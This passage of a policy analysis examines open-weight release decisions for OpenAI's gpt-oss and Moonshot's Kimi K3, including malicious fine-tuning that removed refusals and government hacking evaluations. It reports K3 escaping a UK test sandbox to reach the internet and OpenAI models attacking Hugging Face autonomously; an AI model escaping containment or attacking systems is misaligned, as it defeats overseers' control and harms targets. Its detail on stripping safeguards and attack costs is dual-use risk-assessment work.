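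Withdrawing a model quickly makes little difference after that point. Microsoft's researchers acted within about a day and Runway after 22 months, and copies remained available in both cases. Runway's delay did give people more time to build on the model, so a quick withdrawal is still better than a slow one. But a developer that wants to be able to stop a release because of a late finding has to share the weights with few enough people that it can still enforce that decision. If it sends them to partners a week before launch, it needs those partners to agree to hold them back as well.

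## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025: two postponements and a release

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its language models private for nearly six years. In August 2025, after two postponements, it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI said the second postponement was for safety testing, and it later published a detailed account of its tests.

### The dates OpenAI gave

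On March 31, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release an open-weight language model "in the coming months". He repeated the promise at the TED conference and in testimony to a US Senate committee, according to ASCII.jp (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that OpenAI was aiming to release the model before the end of June.

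On June 10 Altman wrote on X that people should "expect it later this summer but not june". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) quotes his reason, that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" and needed a bit longer. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* points out that Altman never explained what the team had done. The post did not mention safety, so the first postponement looks like an ordinary delay to improve the product.

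A month later The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model would debut "as soon as next week" (reproduced in OODA Loop). On Friday, July 11, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but was delaying because "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". Gizmodo (2025) quotes the rest of the post, in which Altman said OpenAI did not know how long this would take and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

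OpenAI published the weights in two sizes on August 5 (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks after its planned July launch.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | When the public could expect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Announced the model | "In the coming months" |
| June 10 | Postponed, citing a research result | "Later this summer but not june" |
| July 11 | Postponed, citing safety tests | No date |
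| August 5 | Published the weights | – |

The July date was a much weaker commitment than it now seems, because OpenAI had not announced it. The public had known of it for two days, as a rumour, when Altman confirmed and cancelled it in the same post. OpenAI's only public commitment at that point was "later this summer", which allowed a release as late as September, and it met that commitment in August. So gpt-oss is poor evidence that a developer will break a firm public date for safety reasons.

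The delay is some evidence that a company will postpone a release even when it has shared the date privately with partners. The Verge's sources said that OpenAI had been demonstrating the model to developers and researchers for months, and that Azure, Hugging Face and other large cloud providers would offer it. Those companies had presumably prepared for a particular week, and OpenAI was willing to disrupt their plans. Altman could also have let the week pass without comment, since OpenAI had no official date.

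### Training a model to be as harmful as possible

Until then, developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this ignores the fine-tuning an attacker would do first. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the historical way to deal with the challenges of an open model was "to ignore them".

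Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models at about 117 billion parameters, in the way they thought an attacker would. They called the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

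Their main tool was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not suffer. From there they made two specialised versions:

- For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it collections of biology problems, with extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts.
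- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI did not release either version.

The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights the company had not released, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted version. They did not maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That error would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is safer than the opposite error when a developer is deciding whether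 to publish.

### What the tests found

Four biology tests mattered most. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's technical description of the models, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
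| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

Testing the model only as released would have been very misleading. On the questions in the first row, the version that OpenAI published scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it outscored the experts.

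The fine-tuned model did well on tests of biology knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. This is reassuring to the extent that an amateur trying to make a pathogen would get stuck on the practical steps. But most of these tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, and nobody measured whether real novices did better with the model's help.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level competition challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack, every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, in that it managed its time badly, misused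 its tools and gave up on promising approaches. More training on hacking did not fix these weaknesses, but a better general-purpose model might well do so, and the result is therefore weak evidence about the next generation.

They also asked how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. They fitted their results to the formula

success rate after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *α* measures how independent the attempts are. If *α* is 1, every retry is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each retry helps less. By this estimate the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could afford that when searching a private copy of some open-source code for weaknesses, but 367 attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

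Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the data and roughly halved several biology datasets. AISI had rated this kind of safeguard, filtering, as much more durable than defences added after training. The halving, however, made no noticeable difference. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This does not contradict AISI, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, but a developer should not count on light filtering.

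### The comparison with o3

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI classes a model's biology capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice questions and below it on everything else. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, gpt-oss is also below High.

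The argument is valid, but it depends on the rating of o3 being correct, and o3 was near the threshold. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four standard biology tests. OpenAI also treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product described in a July 17 document, as High in biology. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, it could have corrected the mistake for o3, which it hosted, but not for gpt-oss once the weights were public.

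SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. But in a wider assessment, which included longer tasks and attempts by specialists to get harmful help, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also simple, and other researchers have improved models' performance by running them with better software. This matters more for published weights than for a hosted model, because people will still be able to combine gpt-oss with tools that didn't exist in 2025.

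### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and the results of a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

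METR (2025) made seventeen of the recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA. METR thought this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High, because it was the only one of the four standard biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version, because an earlier one had overestimated performance, and gave the biology model more practice at the same kind of task. It also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that scientists had carried out in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so a model could not do well by remembering the answers.

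These were real improvements, and some could have produced a worse result for OpenAI. If the extra practice had led gpt-oss to outscore the experts on ProtocolQA, the company would have lost its best argument that the model was below High.

OpenAI turned down other requests. One reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because the test picked up something the others missed, and said broader changes to the criteria were "out of scope for this release". It also declined to rerun every test with a method that lets the model make several attempts and submits the best one, because it expected little gain.

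OpenAI had limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation to improve the tests counted only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which would have ruled out a long uplift trial with human volunteers. The reviewers also did not have to consider the possibility that a better-resourced company would retrain gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and publish the result, although further training by hobbyists had caused much of the harm from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

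METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it had no power to stop the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one. The comparison concerned how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear criteria for the High level.

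### Which result would have stopped the release

METR had marked that request as urgent. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results, likely threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised it again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

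So OpenAI may have had a stop condition, which is more than it had for GPT-2, but nobody outside the company can check it or tell whether the company moved the threshold after seeing the score. A secret threshold could still restrain the people who run the tests if someone with authority holds them to it.

Judging from the published tests, if the fine-tuned model had beaten the experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as well as on the written questions, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the results, would probably have struggled to rate it below High. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and OpenAI had just shown that it could remove gpt-oss's safeguards without harming its abilities. OpenAI would then probably have had to change the model substantially or keep its weights private. But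 it never publicly committed to doing either, and its holistic review process could have led to a different decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning, and the release went ahead.

### Marginal risk as a rule for release

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give people dangerous biological abilities that they could not already get from another downloadable model. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this question more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little after publication. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it.

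The position paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* had earlier proposed a framework for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of all existing technologies, which would include search engines and textbooks. The paper found that research was still too limited to measure this added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's comparison was narrower and easier to carry out, because the company could give several models the same tests.

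The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the written questions, it was within the margin of error of all three Chinese models. Both the fine-tuned and ordinary versions of gpt-oss clearly outperformed those models on TroubleshootingBench. That result deserves some weight because TroubleshootingBench was the test that models were least likely to have seen before and the one closest to practical laboratory work, though gpt-oss still scored below the experts on it.

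The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks, while OpenAI was still testing it, because two other companies released comparable models. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

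The main objection to using marginal risk as a rule for release is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 30 on some test of dangerous help, most experts agree that no public model should score above 50, and every developer is willing to publish a model that beats the current best by 3 points. The first release brings the best score to 33, the next to 36, and the seventh to 51. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 3 points, and none of them ever has to decide whether to pass 50. The GPT-2 releases had a mild version of this problem within a single company. Here the problem involves several competitors, each of which can cite the others' releases to justify its own, and gpt-oss became part of the baseline for later releases.

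Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases does not "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large step. They also warn that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

Defenders of the marginal standard can reply that keeping gpt-oss private would have achieved little because people could download Kimi K2 instead. The Brown students made a similar argument about GPT-2. This argument is hard to rebut when applied to a single release.

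This argument depends on Kimi K2 being as useful to an attacker as gpt-oss, and test scores do not settle that. Kimi K2 has nearly a trillion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Someone who could not afford to run Kimi K2, let alone fine-tune it, might be able to afford gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out.

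The reply also justifies too much if every developer adopts it. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem because a developer can consider what others have published while its model is below the ceiling, but cannot release a model that reaches it. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a ceiling. gpt-oss was assessed as below High and close to existing open models, so both standards allowed its release and OpenAI did not have to choose between them. If a model reached High after another company had published one just as dangerous, the marginal standard would let OpenAI release it, but a ceiling would forbid it. The gpt-oss documents do not specify which standard would take precedence.

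### Whether Kimi K2 caused the delay

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, the same day Altman announced the postponement. Some people online concluded that OpenAI feared being outshone and had used safety as an excuse, though Gizmodo found no confirmation of this. Yuchen Jin offered a third explanation on X on July 13, writing that the Kimi theory was fun but that OpenAI had "realized a big issue just before release". Jin called the reason absurd but would not say what it was, so the issue could have been a safety finding, a technical fault or something else.

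OpenAI has considered its rivals when planning open releases. In an October 2022 email to the board, disclosed in Musk v. Altman and quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does". Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email makes a commercial motive for gpt-oss more believable in general. But Altman's reasoning favours publishing early, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI would wait three weeks after a rival had published, unless it used the time to make its model stronger.

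The best evidence for the official reason is that OpenAI ran more safety tests after July 11. It must have, because it tested Kimi K2 on biology, and nobody could download that model before then. If OpenAI had launched in the week it originally planned, it would have had only a few days to make that comparison. Safety testing therefore took up part of the delay, but this doesn't show that the need for testing caused the postponement, because a company that postponed for commercial reasons might have used the extra time in the same way.

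Altman said that OpenAI needed to run more tests, and the company did not report a bad result. This is closer to Meta's reason for holding back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 than to a lab stopping a release because of what it had found. From the public evidence, unfinished testing seems the most likely main cause, perhaps with some relief at not having to launch in the same week as Kimi K2.

OpenAI's internal records could settle the question. The most useful would be a dated list of the safety tests still outstanding on July 10, before Kimi K2 appeared. The official reason would look sound if the list included important biology tests, but like a pretext if the list was empty and the company added tests only after deciding to wait. The Safety Advisory Group's minutes would show whether anyone had asked for a delay, and because of which result.

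Comparing the weights that OpenAI was ready to publish in mid-July with those it published in August would also help. Identical weights, or changes confined to refusals and other safety behaviour, would suggest that the delay was for testing. If OpenAI had spent the three weeks improving the model's coding or mathematics, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. The comparison would also show whether OpenAI modified the model at all during the July postponement. Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final" version with similar capabilities to the released one, so OpenAI changed something before publication, but the change may have been routine.

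## Kimi K3 in July 2026: test results four days before the promised date

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of its new model Kimi K3 by a specific date. Four days before that date, British and American government testers reported that K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model they had tested. Moonshot published the weights on schedule. This is a closer test than any earlier release of whether a late finding can stop an announced release, because the date was firm, the finding was public, and Moonshot still had time to act on it.

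### From the launch to the weights

Moonshot AI launched K3 on July 16 in its own apps and through its API. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights "by July 27, 2026" and said a technical report would follow. The promise had no conditions, such as completing safety tests. Moonshot wrote that in the meantime it was settling technical details with the companies that would host the model and with open-source maintainers.

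K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot said it trailed only two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within days.

On July 25, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a countdown to the release, with 1 day, 20 hours and 49 minutes remaining and 230 people waiting. The page was under Moonshot's account and said the weights would appear "right here on this page", but it did not name its author. Moonshot probably supplied the description and used a Hugging Face template, since the offer to email people on release looks like a feature of the site. The 230 people waiting can't have put much pressure on the company. The customers who could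 not subscribe, and the hosting companies preparing to serve them, mattered more.

The government results came out on Thursday, July 23. Moonshot published the weights and the technical report late on Monday, July 27, Caixin Global reported. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights had arrived "as promised" and took up 1.56 terabytes, and that seven companies were already offering the model. Moonshot did not delay the release, and it announced no change to the model in response to the tests.

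### What the testers measured

Until July 23, outsiders had little evidence about K3. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, collected conflicting informal results from the first week. On one private security benchmark, K3 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model whose jump in hacking ability AISI ranks among the largest it has seen. Another tester was disappointed to find K3 weaker than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most security tasks.

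UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave a clearer answer. This joint assessment by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported two tests of the hosted model.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The early milestones are making the flawed code run and crashing the program. The model must then read and write memory at will, and after that control which instructions the program runs next. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

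The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in which GLM-5.2 had stalled after step 11. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts with access to it. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
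| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that reached arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but well short of the closed models.

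K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which the averages don't show. It appears to have been the first open-weight model to do so. Four closed models had done it before, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if told to and given initial access to the network.

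K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. This mattered little for the weight release, but it meant people could already use the hosted version for such attacks.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and noted that the simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, that setting off alarms carries no penalty, and that the builders deliberately included a route to the goal. K3 would therefore probably do worse against a well-run company than it did in the test.

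The way Moonshot hosted K3 also meant that the testers could run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, which covers one kind of task against one piece of software. On the scale they use for these estimates, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. K3's score is less certain than those of the other models, which attempted more tasks in more areas of hacking.

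Ten attempts at the network attack are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

The institutes updated their assessment on August 12 without saying what they had changed. K3's main score seems to have stayed the same, since Shen had already reported it as 32.2% on July 24. The weights had been out for more than two weeks by the time of the update, so no new result in it could have influenced the release.

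### Whether the results should have stopped the release

Moonshot had a fair case for publishing if K3 is judged by its marginal risk, as OpenAI partly judged gpt-oss. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2. K3 improved on it by eight percentage points in one test and six steps in the other, and neither model achieved arbitrary code execution in V8. K3 is also so large that few people can run a private copy. Its weights would fill about twenty 80-gigabyte chips, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. Most users would have to rent K3 from a hosting company, which can at least close their accounts.

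Publishing the weights also had benefits for defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face had just used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI models acting autonomously. Closed models can be harder to use for security work because they refuse some of it. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that on the company's own programming benchmark, which includes security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused or triggered a fallback on 14 of the 80 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.

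The finding that K3 was "significantly below" the strongest models is weaker support for release than it sounds. UK AISI / CAISI had the safeguards on the American models turned off to measure their full ability, and the public cannot turn them off. In August an attacker would be choosing between K3, which had few safeguards to begin with, and more capable models whose owners could block requests and ban users. What K3 could do, and how much it improved on GLM-5.2, would matter more to that attacker than how far it trailed the strongest models.

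K3 could be a considerable help to an attacker willing to keep trying. Suppose it has a 10% chance of completing the simulated attack, and attempts are independent. Then the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. K3 was modestly cheaper than Opus, according to thezvi, so 22 attempts would probably cost less than $2,000. On a real network, failed attempts might raise alarms, but an attacker with a long list of poorly defended companies could try each one once.

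Comparing K3 with GLM-5.2 also has the weakness of any marginal standard, which is that it can overlook how much successive increases add up to. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and K3's weights followed less than six weeks later. Two more six-step improvements would bring an open-weight model to step 29, slightly past the July average for the strongest American models.

The institutes also reported no results after malicious fine-tuning, the method OpenAI had used on gpt-oss a year earlier, and they could hardly have run this test properly without the weights. The test might have mattered a great deal for K3, because the model was far behind the best closed models at hacking but about as good as them at general work on a computer's command line, scoring 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against 88.0% for Claude Fable 5.

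The Decoder and a commenter quoted by thezvi suggest that gap may exist because Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Those models refuse many hacking tasks, so K3 would have had few good examples to learn from. If so, an attacker might supply the missing examples through fine-tuning. OpenAI found that gpt-oss gained little from such training because its weaknesses were general, such as poor use of time. K3 was much better at long tasks and might have gained more. This is speculative, but Moonshot could have tested it before the release.

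The assessment didn't cover biology either. thezvi found no sign of safeguards against biological misuse, and noted that K3 had beaten Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of judgment in computational biology. That result was a reason to test whether K3 could help with biological weapons, which the benchmark does not measure.

On this evidence, a permanent halt would have been hard to justify. K3 was only moderately more capable than the best model attackers already had, and the one attack it completed was on a network with no defenders. But a delay of a few weeks seems justified, because the missing tests could have changed the decision and Moonshot could not reverse the release. The delay would also have given companies more time to strengthen their defences, which is one reason AISI gives for why the gap between closed and open models matters.

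Moonshot had not published a stop condition, so its management could treat the results as grounds for releasing K3 or for holding it back. A rule against releasing any model that completed the network attack would have stopped K3, but one barring only models that achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench would not have.

### What Moonshot tested and how it responded

Moonshot had tested K3's hacking ability itself, but the public learned of this only once the weights were available. Its launch post contained almost nothing about risks or how to reduce them, as thezvi pointed out at the time. The technical report, published on July 27, describes two levels of cybersecurity tests, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*.

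At the first level, K3 searched open-source software and found 16 previously unknown flaws. Defenders can fix such flaws, but anyone with the weights could search for more. At the second level, K3 had to produce working attacks. It failed 75% of the tasks that required it to exploit the kernel, the core of an operating system, to turn a limited account into one with greater control of the machine. It often gained a foothold but could not finish the attack. It also chose poor strategies against the system's defences, got stuck in unproductive debugging, or submitted an answer without checking it enough.

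These results were more worrying than the zero out of 41 on ExploitBench. If K3 failed on 75% of the kernel tasks, it presumably produced complete exploits on the other 25%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different software and may differ in difficulty. But someone who had seen only the government's score could easily have concluded that K3 couldn't yet complete an exploit.

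Moonshot must have had at least some of these results before July 27, since it had to write the report. If it had published them with the hosted launch, the government testers could have looked more closely at kernel attacks during the preview window. Instead, Moonshot and the testers each had evidence that would have helped the other, and the public could combine it only after the weights were released.

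The rest of the release documents contain little about safety. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't mention safety. The model card lists dozens of results for coding, office work and vision but no safety evaluation. Moonshot counted how often its rivals' models refused tasks on its programming benchmark but gave no figure for K3.

Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the government assessment. It also did not respond to Scientific American for Krywko's article, which appeared the same day. Without a statement from the company, outsiders cannot tell whether its managers considered a delay and rejected it or never discussed one.

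The results may still have influenced Moonshot's next release. In October, Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from a successor, K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's own tests could have prompted this as easily as the government's.

### Who could have stopped it

Moonshot's management could have kept the weights private by not uploading them, provided that nobody else had a copy. But Moonshot had spent the preview window preparing hosting partners, and seven companies were offering K3 on the day of the release, so some partners may have received the weights early. If they did, Moonshot would have needed their cooperation to stop the release, as Stability AI needed Runway's in 2022.

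Moonshot also had strong commercial reasons to keep to the date. It could not serve all its customers, and publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own computers. Moonshot could still earn money from larger hosting businesses, because its licence requires a separate agreement with any whose group revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Caixin Global reported that Moonshot was exploring a sale of shares in Hong Kong within six months and a funding round that could value it at more than $30 billion. Announcing during these plans that the model might be too dangerous to publish would have cost the company money.

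Hugging Face could have refused to host the weights. This would have inconvenienced Moonshot, but the model card also links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, and Moonshot could have hosted the weights on its own servers.

AISI and CAISI could publish their findings but not block the release. The White House had a voluntary 30-day review, but thezvi reports that Moonshot had not submitted K3 for it. A review that began on the day of the hosted launch would have ended in mid-August, well after the promised date. The commentator Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, wondered whether California or the European Union would try to apply their own rules for advanced AI to Moonshot. thezvi expected neither to act for now.

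American officials were discussing a different complaint. On July 22 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. The next day, when the test results came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions if the government confirmed that Moonshot had stolen intellectual property. The government might also put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to it.

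These threats gave Moonshot little reason to hold back the weights on safety grounds. Sanctions would have punished the company for how it had trained K3, so delaying the release for more hacking tests would not have reduced the risk of sanctions. A quick release may even have seemed safer to Moonshot, because sanctions could make it harder to work with American hosts but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

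Washington was also divided over whether there should be less open AI or more. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) describes the reaction on July 21, two days before the assessment. David Sacks, President Trump's outgoing AI adviser, said the guardrails on American models were making the country less competitive. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, endorsed a call to "let the free market work".

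The technology industry then organised against broad restrictions. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter arguing that open models were vital for security and innovation and that governments should make targeted rules. Caixin Global counted 25 organisations backing it at first, including Meta and Microsoft, and 132 by the following Tuesday, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions. An American attempt to block K3 would therefore have met resistance from much of the country's own technology industry as well as from China.

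Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter but denied that open weights inherently make security easier. He warned of cyberattacks and biological misuse and called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. Of the proposals in the debate, this came closest to a power to stop a release, but testing could stop one only if someone could act on a bad result. An American law would also have had limited reach over a company in Beijing that uploads model weights.

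China's government had the most direct influence over Moonshot. Its Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law and called the American position "AI hegemony". Once the release had become part of a dispute between the two countries, a delay could have looked like giving in to Washington, even if Moonshot had decided on it for technical reasons.

### Government tests before and after the weights

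The K3 assessment came earlier in the release process than previous government tests of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and published the results in December. It assessed GLM-5.2 faster, but still finished three weeks after that model's release.

| Model | Weights published | Government result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | Published December 12, 2025 | 36 days after the weights |
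| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | Completed July 8, 2026 | 22 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | Published July 23, 2026 | 4 days before the weights |

CAISI's late evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking did little harm. CAISI found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 and behind the leading American models, and in its first month people downloaded it less than 5% as often as gpt-oss. But if the evaluation had found something alarming, the result would have come five weeks too late to stop the release.

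Independent researchers have been slow too. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, and by the time Lawfare described an evaluation of it as recent, the company had already released Kimi K2.7 Code. Results published after the next model is out are mainly useful for understanding the trend.

AISI at first planned to follow the same pattern with K3, writing in its July comparison of open and closed models that it would test K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. But within days it was testing the hosted model with CAISI. Neither body explained the change, though K3's popularity and strong general results would have been good reasons to hurry. The preview window made the earlier test possible, and the testers knew from the announced date how long they had.

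The government testers published their results a week after the hosted launch, four days before the promised release date. That left Moonshot enough time to cancel the upload, but far too little to filter the training data and retrain the model. It was probably also too little for a serious test of malicious fine-tuning on a model this large. Moonshot could have made a better-informed decision in the same eleven days between launch and release if it had given the testers deeper access at the start or shown them its own kernel results.

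Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, later ran its own copy of K3 and tested some of what the assessment had left out. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on it. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest set, which uses real targets, but solved nothing in it. On the whole, the results support the government's view that K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. They also show that K3 could recover from setbacks over a long attack.

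On August 10, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted service with the published weights running on another company's servers. Only the hosted service had a filter. The audit also tested the hosted service with step-by-step reasoning on and the published weights with it off, so it cannot show how much of any difference came from the filter. Outsiders could not test the model without the filter until Moonshot published the weights.

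The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* reports that K3 also escaped a British test environment and reached the internet by exploiting a configuration flaw. The joint assessment does not mention this.

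## October 2026: testing between the preview and the weights

Three Western companies published the weights of large models between October 15 and October 29, 2026. The American startup Reflection AI and the French company Mistral had told the public when to expect the weights, so each had time for testing between announcement and release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Meta does not seem to have announced its release in advance.

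| Model | Promise | Weights published | Outside safety testers | Statement that results could change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection's Beam 1.0 | On October 5: later that month | October 16 | None found | None found |
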